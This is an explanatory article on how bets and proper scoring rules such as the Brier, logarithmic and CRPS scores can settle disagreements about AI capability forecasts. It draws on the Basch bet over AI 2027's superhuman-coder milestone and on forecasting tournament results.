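# Wagers and scoring rules for settling disagreements about AI capability forecasts

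## What a bet on an AI forecast consists of

In a wager on an AI forecast, two people who disagree about how fast artificial intelligence will advance write down a statement about AI that will prove true or false by some date, and whoever is wrong pays the other. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecaster's stated probabilities once the outcomes are known. Two forecasters can use it to compare their records, or one can pay the other the difference in their scores, even when neither was completely right or wrong.

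The disagreements behind these bets are wide. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to take over all of a company's AI research from its human staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts behind such forecasts make the research tasks AI can handle look at least thirty times as long as they are.

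### The Basch bet

A bet of $100 a side is enough to show the parts of a bet on an AI forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might take over coding at the leading company, then AI research itself, with superintelligence following in 2027. Most of its authors work at a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. On its *About Us* page, the nonprofit offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. It also offers to bet with anyone who disagrees about a forecast.

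Diego Basch took them up on it. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, he bet that AI will not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. If it does, the project gets $100 from him, and if it doesn't, he gets $100. (The project confirmed one other bet at the same time, with the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, on how accurate the scenario as a whole will prove.)

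The proposition, the statement that must turn out true or false, is that AI will reach the milestone. The deadline is the last day of 2028. Each side's stake, the sum it loses if it is wrong, is $100, so the odds, the ratio of the two stakes, are even. The judge is Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel. The remaining part is the resolution criteria, the written rules for what evidence decides the proposition, by when and according to whom. In this bet, the announcement is two or three sentences long, and applying the criteria depends almost entirely on what "superhuman coder" means.

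Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define that term precisely in *Timelines Forecast*. The leading company must be able to run, on 5% of its computing budget, 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must on average finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 such engineers would need to run 15,000 agents, each taking an average of 16 minutes to do what takes the best engineer eight hours. The agents have to implement experiments but need not decide which ones to run. The system counts once the company has developed it internally, even if it is never released.

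Because of that last point, Rauch may have the awkward job of ruling on something that exists only inside one firm. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the same worry about a prediction by Anthropic, since public evidence could settle it late if the developer does not quickly release its most powerful AIs. Even invited outsiders can struggle to show what they saw. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

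Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no significant disruption of supply chains, but Basch's bet, as announced, makes no exception for these events. If governments or the companies themselves stop frontier development before the coder arrives, Basch wins, even though the forecast would not have been wrong on its own terms. The project's authors called for such a pause in November 2026, and they may well lose $100 if it happens.

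### Odds and the break-even probability

The stakes also fix the break-even probability, the probability at which a bettor expects neither to gain nor to lose. Suppose a bettor risks *a* to win *b* and gives himself a probability *p* of winning. He expects to gain *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*, which comes to zero when

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*),

that is, his own stake divided by the total pot. In the Basch bet this is 100/200, or 50%. The project expects to profit if it gives the milestone more than 50%, and Basch expects to profit if he gives it less.

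Suppose Basch had offered 4 to 1 instead, putting up $400 against the project's $100. A bet on the coder would then break even at a probability of only 100/500, or 20%. The table gives the expected gain from a $100 bet that the coder will arrive in time.

| Probability given to the coder | Even odds ($100 to win $100) | 4 to 1 ($100 to win $400) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −$80 | −$50 |
| 20% | −$60 | $0 |
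| 30% | −$40 | +$50 |
| 50% | $0 | +$150 |
| 60% | +$20 | +$200 |

If a believer gives the coder a 30% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%, both would want to bet against it at even odds, so they can't bet with each other, even though one thinks it three times as likely as the other does. If the believer instead stakes $100 at 4 to 1 and the sceptic bets against, each expects to gain $50. Two people can both expect to profit only when the break-even probability falls between their probabilities, so a doubter often has to offer long odds to find a taker.

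By this arithmetic, the even bet seems a strange one for the project to accept. A forecaster's median is the date by which he gives the event a 50% chance. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and the median of three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch was 2033. Both imply a chance below 50% by the end of 2028. Jurkovic's median was 2028, about the break-even point, but he was not one of the scenario's authors. So Lifland, at least, should have preferred Basch's side. Kokotajlo, whom his colleagues call the most bullish of them, may have preferred the other side.

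*Comments on AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called the scenario's title odd on these grounds. The reply there was that 2027 was roughly each forecaster's modal year, the single most likely one, and the median can fall well after the mode. The AI Futures Project has illustrated this with a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, any of which would delay AI. Each probably won't happen, but if the three are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A scenario writer can reasonably leave all three out, but a bettor has to count them because any of them could delay AI past the bet's deadline.

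The forecasters' beliefs have since changed a good deal, but the price of the bet is fixed. Until early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a related milestone, the "automated coder", was late 2029, a year past Basch's deadline. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April his median moved to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's report on Anthropic followed, and by November everyone who wrote the new update expected a superhuman AI researcher, which the scenario places after the coder, in 2027. If they are right, the bet now looks cheap, although it looked doubtful on Lifland's own numbers in 2025.

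Moving the deadline by a year can change which side of a bet someone takes. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He adds that, without an effort to slow down, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. So he would bet against one arriving by December 2027 but, absent a slowdown, would bet on one arriving by December 2028.

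### What people want from a bet

Hardly anyone makes these bets for the money. One aim is to make people pay for careless claims, though $100 is a small loss for a professional, and a commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* complained that small bets allow "cheap signaling". For someone who forecasts for a living, the embarrassment of a public loss probably matters more than the money. Bettors also have motives besides belief, so the odds they accept are an imperfect guide to what they think.

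Others bet to put their predictions on the public record. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, has a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* explains that each will make his promised donation whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still donates $20,000, but to a charity he chooses. They say they want to contribute concrete predictions to public discussion. Their judge, unlike Basch's, is a panel with broad discretion, which can consult anyone it likes and take months to decide. An open challenge can go on the record before anyone accepts it, as did the one in Fortune's *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000* (2022).

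Betting pushes people to say what would prove them wrong, which seems to me the benefit that is hardest to get any other way. People can argue for years about whether AI progress is "fast", but they cannot bet on it until they agree on what would count. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague and tried to make theirs concrete and quantitative. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives specific probabilities to provide "a clear basis for disagreement". A bet requires the critic to be specific too. Basch, for example, has committed himself on one of his views about AI coding.

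### Private bets, markets and tournaments

The Basch bet is a private bet, in which two parties choose the proposition, agree on the odds and name someone to decide who won. They can bet on anything they both understand, but each has to find a willing opponent and trust that person to pay.

In a prediction market, many traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a proposition turns out true. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 40 cents, people read the price as a probability of about 40%. A single small trade can move that price. In the play-money market *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans in coding ability by January 2027?* (2025), one purchase of 10 units of play money moved it from 39% to 45%. Bets that sound similar can also have different terms. The market's creator required that an AI agent be able to replace any human developer in all their technical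 work, but exempted work specific to AI research. Basch's bet covers only the coding tasks of AI research, so the two could easily resolve differently.

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers put the same questions to many forecasters, collect a probability from each and score them all afterwards. Entrants compete for rank or prizes instead of trading, so nobody needs an opponent who holds the contrary view. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people in contests such as the Metaculus Cup. It also criticises prediction markets and Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, for covering only a small sample of general-interest questions. This limited coverage is one reason people still make private bets.

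### The sceptic who has no date

A point prediction is a single date, number or probability that someone gives as his own forecast. A bet usually sets one point prediction against another, which works well when both sides have one. FutureSearch's forecasters are doubters who do have one. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, they explained why they expected the last steps to the superhuman coder to take longer than Lifland and Jurkovic did. They allowed 13.5 months for making the agents fast and cheap enough, compared with Lifland's 6.9 and Jurkovic's 6, and 14.7 months for unforeseen difficulties, compared with 5.5 and 3. Their median date for the superhuman coder was 2033 and Jurkovic's was 2028, so they could make an even bet with him on whether it would arrive by 2030, and both sides would expect to win.

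Many sceptics have nothing like this to offer. They object to a class of forecasts that share a source, a method or a direction. Naam objects to a method. He argues that benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers test AI systems, favour tidy work that a machine can mark as success or failure, and that forecasts extrapolated from them inherit this bias. He finds that on the companies' internal tasks, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on jobs of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. This is a reason to distrust every forecast that extrapolates from benchmarks, whether it points to 2027 or 2032, but it does not show which year would be more accurate.

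A class of predictions can share a source, as those in *AI 2027* do. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, treat its predictions as one class in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They put progress on its quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that to about 75%. A class can also share a direction. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a cluster of views that AI will soon automate its own improvement, soon far exceed human ability and then transform the world very quickly. He points out that each view combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about speed and scale. Someone can accept the claims about direction and still distrust all the claims about speed.

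Such a sceptic may have no single probability to give, because he may refuse both sides of the bet over a wide range of odds rather than switch sides at one point. He might gladly bet against the superhuman coder at a break-even probability of 50% and on it at 5%, but decline everything in between because he thinks nobody, himself included, has grounds for a finer estimate. Basch's bet requires only the first of these attitudes. If a forecaster says 25%, this sceptic has no bet to take, although he may think 25% is as baseless as 60%.

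A single proposition is also a weak test of a class. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives the coder a 60% chance still loses about four such bets in ten, because things he gives 60% happen about 60% of the time. Adding more bets helps only if their outcomes can differ, and in practice they often can't. Ten bets on the same question amount to little more than one bet at ten times the stake. The AI Futures Project found that most of the bets sceptics offered it depended on whether there will be an intelligence explosion, a runaway speed-up as AI improves AI, in 2027 or 2028.

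## How probability forecasts are scored

A bet shows who won but not how confident each side was. If no superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2028, Basch collects $100 whether the AI Futures Project had given its arrival a 55% or a 95% chance. A scoring rule would penalise the 95% forecast more heavily, because it would have been much further from the outcome.

### The Brier score

The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1, but some tournaments double these numbers, so it helps to check which version a published figure uses.

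Without the squaring, forecasters would have a reason to lie. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016) gives the example of an event with a 40% chance, scored by the plain distance between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who says 40% expects to score 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Saying 0% instead gives an expected score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40, which is lower and therefore better. Under that rule, forecasters should round to 0% or 100%.

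Now suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*. His expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster's statement doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*). The other part, (*q* − *p*)², is zero when he states what he believes and positive otherwise, so honesty gives him the lowest expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when only the forecaster's true belief gives the best expected score. Someone who believes 80% expects a score of 0.16 if he says 80% and 0.20 if he says 100%. Saying 85% would raise his expected score by only 0.0025, so small errors have little effect on a Brier score.

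Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, uses the same formula with *p* as the event's true probability. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is irreducible randomness, the same for every contestant, and (*q* − *p*)² is the forecaster's own error. (With *p* as his belief, *p*(1 − *p*) is the score an honest forecaster should expect, and a sceptic can bet that he will do worse.)

### The logarithmic score

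The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits the rule to Good in 1952 and puts a minus sign in front, which makes lower better, so readers also need to check the sign convention before comparing published log scores.

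This rule is strictly proper too. The forecaster's expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*. The slope is positive below that point and negative above it, so the expected score is highest when he reports the probability he believes.

The two rules differ most when a confident forecast fails.

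| Probability given to an event that does not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 95% | 0.90 | −3.00 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | minus infinity |

The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, so a forecaster who was wrong at 99.9% loses hardly more than one who was wrong at 99%. The logarithmic penalty has no limit. There is a good case for this, because 99% and 99.9% are very different claims. At fair odds, a bettor who is 99% confident would risk $99 to win $1, while one who is 99.9% confident would risk $999. But a single careless forecast of 100%, if wrong, incurs an infinite penalty that years of good forecasting can't offset. The choice of rule matters more when a payment depends on the difference in scores, because one question can then decide the whole payment.

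### What counts as a good score

Some habits that require no knowledge of the subject give useful yardsticks for the Brier score.

| Habit | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Say 0% or 100% on the toss of a coin | 0.50 |
| Pick any probability from 0% to 100% at random | 0.33 |
| Say 50% on everything | 0.25 |
| Say 10% on events that happen one time in ten | 0.09 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 0% and 100% scores 0 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of AI forecasting systems, gives one-third as its baseline for a random predictor, which is the average score for probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who says 90%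 and is right 90% of the time averages 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

Raw scores on different sets of questions cannot be compared, because always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.09 when one in ten does. A score of 0.15 is therefore impressive on the first set but worse than forecasting 10% every time on the second. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about hit rates, which also mean little without a measure of difficulty, since a forecaster who is always right about the sunrise has shown no skill. In one count of Metaculus's record, the community forecast six months before resolution averaged 0.127 over 777 questions of every kind and 0.240 over 21 questions about AI. Those two averages alone aren't enough to tell whether the community was worse at forecasting AI or the AI questions were harder.

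A skill score partly solves this by comparing the forecaster with a reference forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score).

A perfect record has a skill of 1, or 100%. A record that only matches the reference has a skill of zero, and a worse one has negative skill. Suppose that ten of 100 possible events happen. The reference forecast gives each event 10% and scores 0.09. A better-informed forecaster picks out 20 events that include all ten, gives each of those 50%, and gives the other 80 events 0%. He scores 0.25 on the 20 and zero on the rest, an average of 0.05, so his skill is 1 − 0.05/0.09, or 44%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so his skill comes entirely from separating likely events from unlikely ones.

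The skill score depends heavily on the reference forecast. The man who wrote 10% a hundred times has a skill of 64% if the reference is 50% on every event, even though he knew nothing about any particular event. A fair test of forecasts about AI needs a reference that is harder to beat, such as a crowd median or a straight-line extension of the recent trend.

Forecasters who answered different questions are even harder to compare. ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between AI systems and people, adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that the adjustment penalizes a poor forecast less if the question was hard and rewards a good forecast less if it was easy. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench uses the market's own Brier score as the measure of difficulty.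 For the rest, it uses a statistical model to estimate difficulty from how all the forecasters performed. The adjusted scores are only as accurate as these difficulty measures, so it is better for two people to answer the same questions when they can.

### Scoring a date or a quantity

Many AI forecasts give a spread of dates instead of a single probability. Such a forecast implies a probability for every deadline: this much by the end of 2027, this much by the end of 2028, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the Brier score at each possible deadline, added up over all of them. If *F*(*x*) is the stated probability that the event has happened by date *x*, and *y* is the date on which it actually happens,

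CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*,

where 1{*x* ≥ *y*} is 1 once the event has happened and 0 before. Lower is better, and the rule is strictly proper.

Suppose two people forecast when an AI milestone will arrive, and it arrives during 2030. To keep the arithmetic short, the table includes only year-end checks of their forecasts.

| By the end of | Fast forecast | Slow forecast | Fast: squared error | Slow: squared error |
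| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 30% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2028 | 60% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 2029 | 80% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 2030 | 90% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2031 | 100% | 80% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 2032 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 1.10 | 0.41 |

The slow forecaster wins clearly. If the milestone had arrived in 2028, the fast forecaster would have won by 0.30 to 1.21. In 2029, midway between their medians, the fast forecaster would have won narrowly, by 0.50 to 0.61, because he had spread his probability over fewer years. Scores are measured in years, so someone who is completely certain of 2030 scores 2 if the milestone arrives in 2028.

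The sum also lets the two forecasters keep a running tally. If 2028 ends without the milestone, the fast forecaster has already collected 0.45 and the slow one 0.05, and later events can't change those scores. This helps with forecasts that run for decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a 25% chance that, if this happens, it will happen by 2039. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039. That forecast can be graded at the end of 2039 instead of 2100, and will score about 0.04 if there is no such agreement by then and 0.64 if there is.

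The same method works for quantities such as benchmark scores or revenue. But averaging a CRPS in years with a CRPS in billions of dollars requires first choosing how many dollars of error to treat as equal to one year of error.

### How many questions it takes

Even on the same questions, the better forecaster often loses. Suppose each event has a true probability of 50%. One forecaster always says 50%, and the other is off by *d*, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The second forecaster's score is worse by *d*² per question on average, but each outcome shifts the difference by *d* in one direction or the other. If he is off by ten percentage points, his score is worse by 0.11 when he leaned away from the outcome and better by 0.09 when he leaned toward it.

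Over *n* independent questions, the expected gap is *d*√*n* standard deviations. This gives the accurate forecaster roughly the following chances of finishing ahead.

| Independent questions | Rival off by 5 points | Rival off by 10 points | Rival off by 20 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| 100 | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 400 | 84% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

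To finish ahead 95% of the time, the accurate forecaster needs about 270 questions against the rival who is off by ten points, and about 1,080 against the one who is off by five.

More realistic simulations give similar results. Aldous spread the true probabilities from 5% to 95% and made both forecasters imperfect. Over 100 questions, the forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat the one with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by a Metaculus employee, tests a perfect forecaster against noisy ones using the logarithmic score. A rival whose forecasts were off by 6.5 points on average still won about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with a fairly large difference in skill, 100 questions produced a statistically significant result less than half the time. One reader replied that if 100 questions can't separate two forecasters,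 perhaps the difference doesn't matter. That is reasonable for someone who only wants decent advice, but less so for two people who have bet money on which of them is the better forecaster.

Large tournaments can also fail to pick out the best forecasters. When Aldous simulated 300 contestants with typical errors from zero to 30 percentage points, the very best ones never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants vary more, and among so many, a few beat the best because their errors happen to lean toward the actual outcomes. The effect weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors, as they probably do on AI. A contestant who cares only about coming first also has a reason to exaggerate, because under a proper scoring rule honest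 forecasts maximize the expected score, not the chance of winning.

All these figures depend on the questions being independent, and questions about AI rarely are. For example, anyone who underrated OpenAI's o3 model was wrong on two benchmarks at once. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best score rose from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

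A standard formula estimates how much information such links remove. If the differences in score on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 100 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones. A thousand are equivalent to about ten, and adding more can't raise the number above that. The accurate forecaster who had an 84% chance of beating his rival over 100 independent questions has about a 62% chance over 100 questions with this correlation. To learn more, the two forecasters need questions whose outcomes have different causes, such as a benchmark score, a revenue figure and a change in the law.

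Forecasters who judge from the same incomplete evidence also tend to err in the same direction, as Aldous points out. Comparing their scores largely cancels these shared errors, so a contest can produce a winner even when all the contestants are badly wrong.

### What AI forecasts have scored

In 2016, a survey asked AI experts when AI would reach various milestones. A later analysis gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further off (0.26) or correspondingly sooner (0.29), so they showed no clear tendency to predict milestones too early or too late. The survey asked for forecasts at 10%, 50% and 90%, and assigning those probabilities at random would score about 0.36, which makes it a more suitable baseline than the 0.25 for saying 50% on everything. The experts' score can't be usefully compared with the 0.121 that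 *Foresight Arena* lists for members of the public on ForecastBench, because the public answered different and probably easier questions.

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, had 111 questions, and 69 of them had resolved clearly by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found an average logarithmic score of 0.701, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the whole range a question allowed. About 70% of the forecasts beat zero. The tournament's average was well below the 2.17 average for all such questions on Metaculus, though its questions may have been harder. Scores also depend on the allowed range, because an even spread is easier to beat when the range is wider.

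Prieto's test for bias is more informative. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should fall evenly across the forecast distributions, as often in the lowest tenth as in the highest. They did across all the questions combined, but the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out. Prieto doubted that some of the measures had much to do with AI progress, since the computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. Forecasts with longer horizons scored no worse, nor did those with fewer forecasters.

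Forecasters again underestimated AI's benchmark results in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, who included experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. If those are the chances of doing at least that well, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50%. For one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. On that question, the experts' forecast was better by only 0.12 on the Brier score and by 1.32 on the logarithmic score.

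Yet across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat a program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant link between accuracy on these short-range questions and views about long-term risk, which makes it harder to settle arguments about the 2030s by scoring forecasts for next year.

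The median forecasts for 2025 from 421 people surveyed by the group AI Digest came much closer to the actual results on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
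| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, use of a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. Three related questions provide almost no evidence about the forecasters' skill.

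The leaderboard deserves similar caution. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st (Kokotajlo) out of 413. These are good results, but they come from about ten questions and cover only the staff who agreed to publish their names. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later, so the 2025 results don't much favor either view. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue.

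The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast was still much too low, but the size of the error is uncertain because each problem is worth almost seven percentage points.

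In spring 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median, and AI had more than seven months left to pass the other two. The median forecasts for when AI would manage eight-hour tasks were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters had been more sceptical about AI than the experts in the 2022 tournament, but here they expected faster progress, and after the Mythos result their date looks the best of the three.

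## How scores become payments between two forecasters

Two forecasters can turn their Brier scores into a bet by agreeing that whoever scores worse pays the other the difference. They have to choose a question and a dollar value for one full point of score, but they don't need to negotiate odds, because their two probabilities determine the odds.

### A bet at the midpoint

Say one forecaster gives an event probability *p* and the other gives it *q*, and let *x* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The first forecaster receives (*q* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)², or pays if this is negative. When the squares are multiplied out, the *x*² terms cancel and leave *q*² − *p*² + 2*x*(*p* − *q*). Taking out the common factor (*p* − *q*) gives

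(*q* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)² = 2(*p* − *q*)(*x* − (*p* + *q*)/2).

The right-hand side is the profit from an ordinary bet. Someone who pays (*p* + *q*)/2 for a contract worth 1 if the event happens makes a profit of *x* − (*p* + *q*)/2. The forecaster with the higher probability buys 2(*p* − *q*) of these contracts from the other. The bet breaks even on average if the event's probability is the midpoint, (*p* + *q*)/2, and its size grows with the disagreement.

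In a bet on AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the two forecasters' probabilities were 16% and 8%. The higher forecaster buys 0.16 of a contract, twice the difference between the forecasts, at the midpoint price of 0.12. He gains 0.16 × 0.88 = 0.1408 points if the event happens and loses 0.16 × 0.12 = 0.0192 if it doesn't. At $1,000 a point, he risks $19.20 to win $140.80.

Based on his own probability, each forecaster expects to gain (*p* − *q*)², which here is 0.0064 points, or $6.40. Only one of them can profit on average, and *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) shows that it is whoever is closer to the true probability. Here, the higher forecaster profits on average if the true chance is above 12%, and the lower one does if it is below. Small disagreements move very little money. At $1,000 a point, forecasters at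 50% and 52% would each expect to gain 40 cents.

The scoring rule also removes a reason to bluff. If the two had agreed on a bet of fixed size at the midpoint of their reports, the higher forecaster would claim 9% instead of 16% to get a better price. Under the scoring rule, claiming 9% would leave him with only an eighth as many contracts. Exaggerating doesn't help either. As he raises his report from 8%, each small step buys a few more contracts at a price equal to the report he has reached. He expects to profit on contracts priced below 16% and lose money on those priced above it, so he does best to stop at 16%. If he went on to 24%, his expected losses on the contracts above 16% would cancel all his expected profit on those below it.

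### Weighted-score wagering

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extend this kind of bet to any number of people with different amounts at stake. Each player hands over a wager, the most he is willing to lose, together with a probability. Once the outcome is known, the operator gives each player a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. One minus the Brier score will do. The operator then averages the scores, counting each in proportion to the player's wager. Each player gets his wager back, plus or minus that wager times the gap between his score and the average:

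profit = wager × (own score − wager-weighted average score).

If forecasters at 16% and 8% wager $1,000 each and are paid relative to their average score, each wins or loses $1,000 times half the difference between their scores. The forecaster at 16% gains $70.40 if the event happens and loses $9.60 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Wager | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
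| 8% | $1,000 | −$213.40 | +$46.60 |
| 16% | $1,000 | −$72.60 | +$27.40 |
| 30% | $2,000 | +$286.00 | −$74.00 |

The mechanism amounts to a midpoint bet between every pair of players. The 16% forecaster is still betting with the 8% player that the event will happen, but he is also betting more money with the 30% player that it won't. On balance, he is now betting against the event, though his forecast hasn't changed.

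Lambert and colleagues prove that, among rules whose payments vary smoothly with the reports, only weighted-score wagering has all five of these properties:

- Budget balance: the profits add up to zero, so nobody has to subsidise the bet.
- Anonymity: payments depend on the reports and wagers, not on who made them.
- Truthfulness: each player expects to earn most by reporting what he believes, whatever the others report.
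- Sybilproofness: nobody gains by splitting his wager among several false identities.
- Normality: when a player changes his report in a way that raises his own expected profit, nobody else's expected profit rises.

A payment scheme can easily fail to be sybilproof. An earlier scheme, by Kilgour and Gerchak, pays each player his own score minus the average of everyone else's. In a three-player contest under that scheme, a player who enters twice raises his expected winnings by a third.

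The theorem does not specify which proper scoring rule to use. In their 2014 paper, Lambert and colleagues also require that a forecast closer to the true probability, measured in percentage points, always earn more on average. Only the Brier score meets this requirement, and they call the result the Brier betting mechanism.

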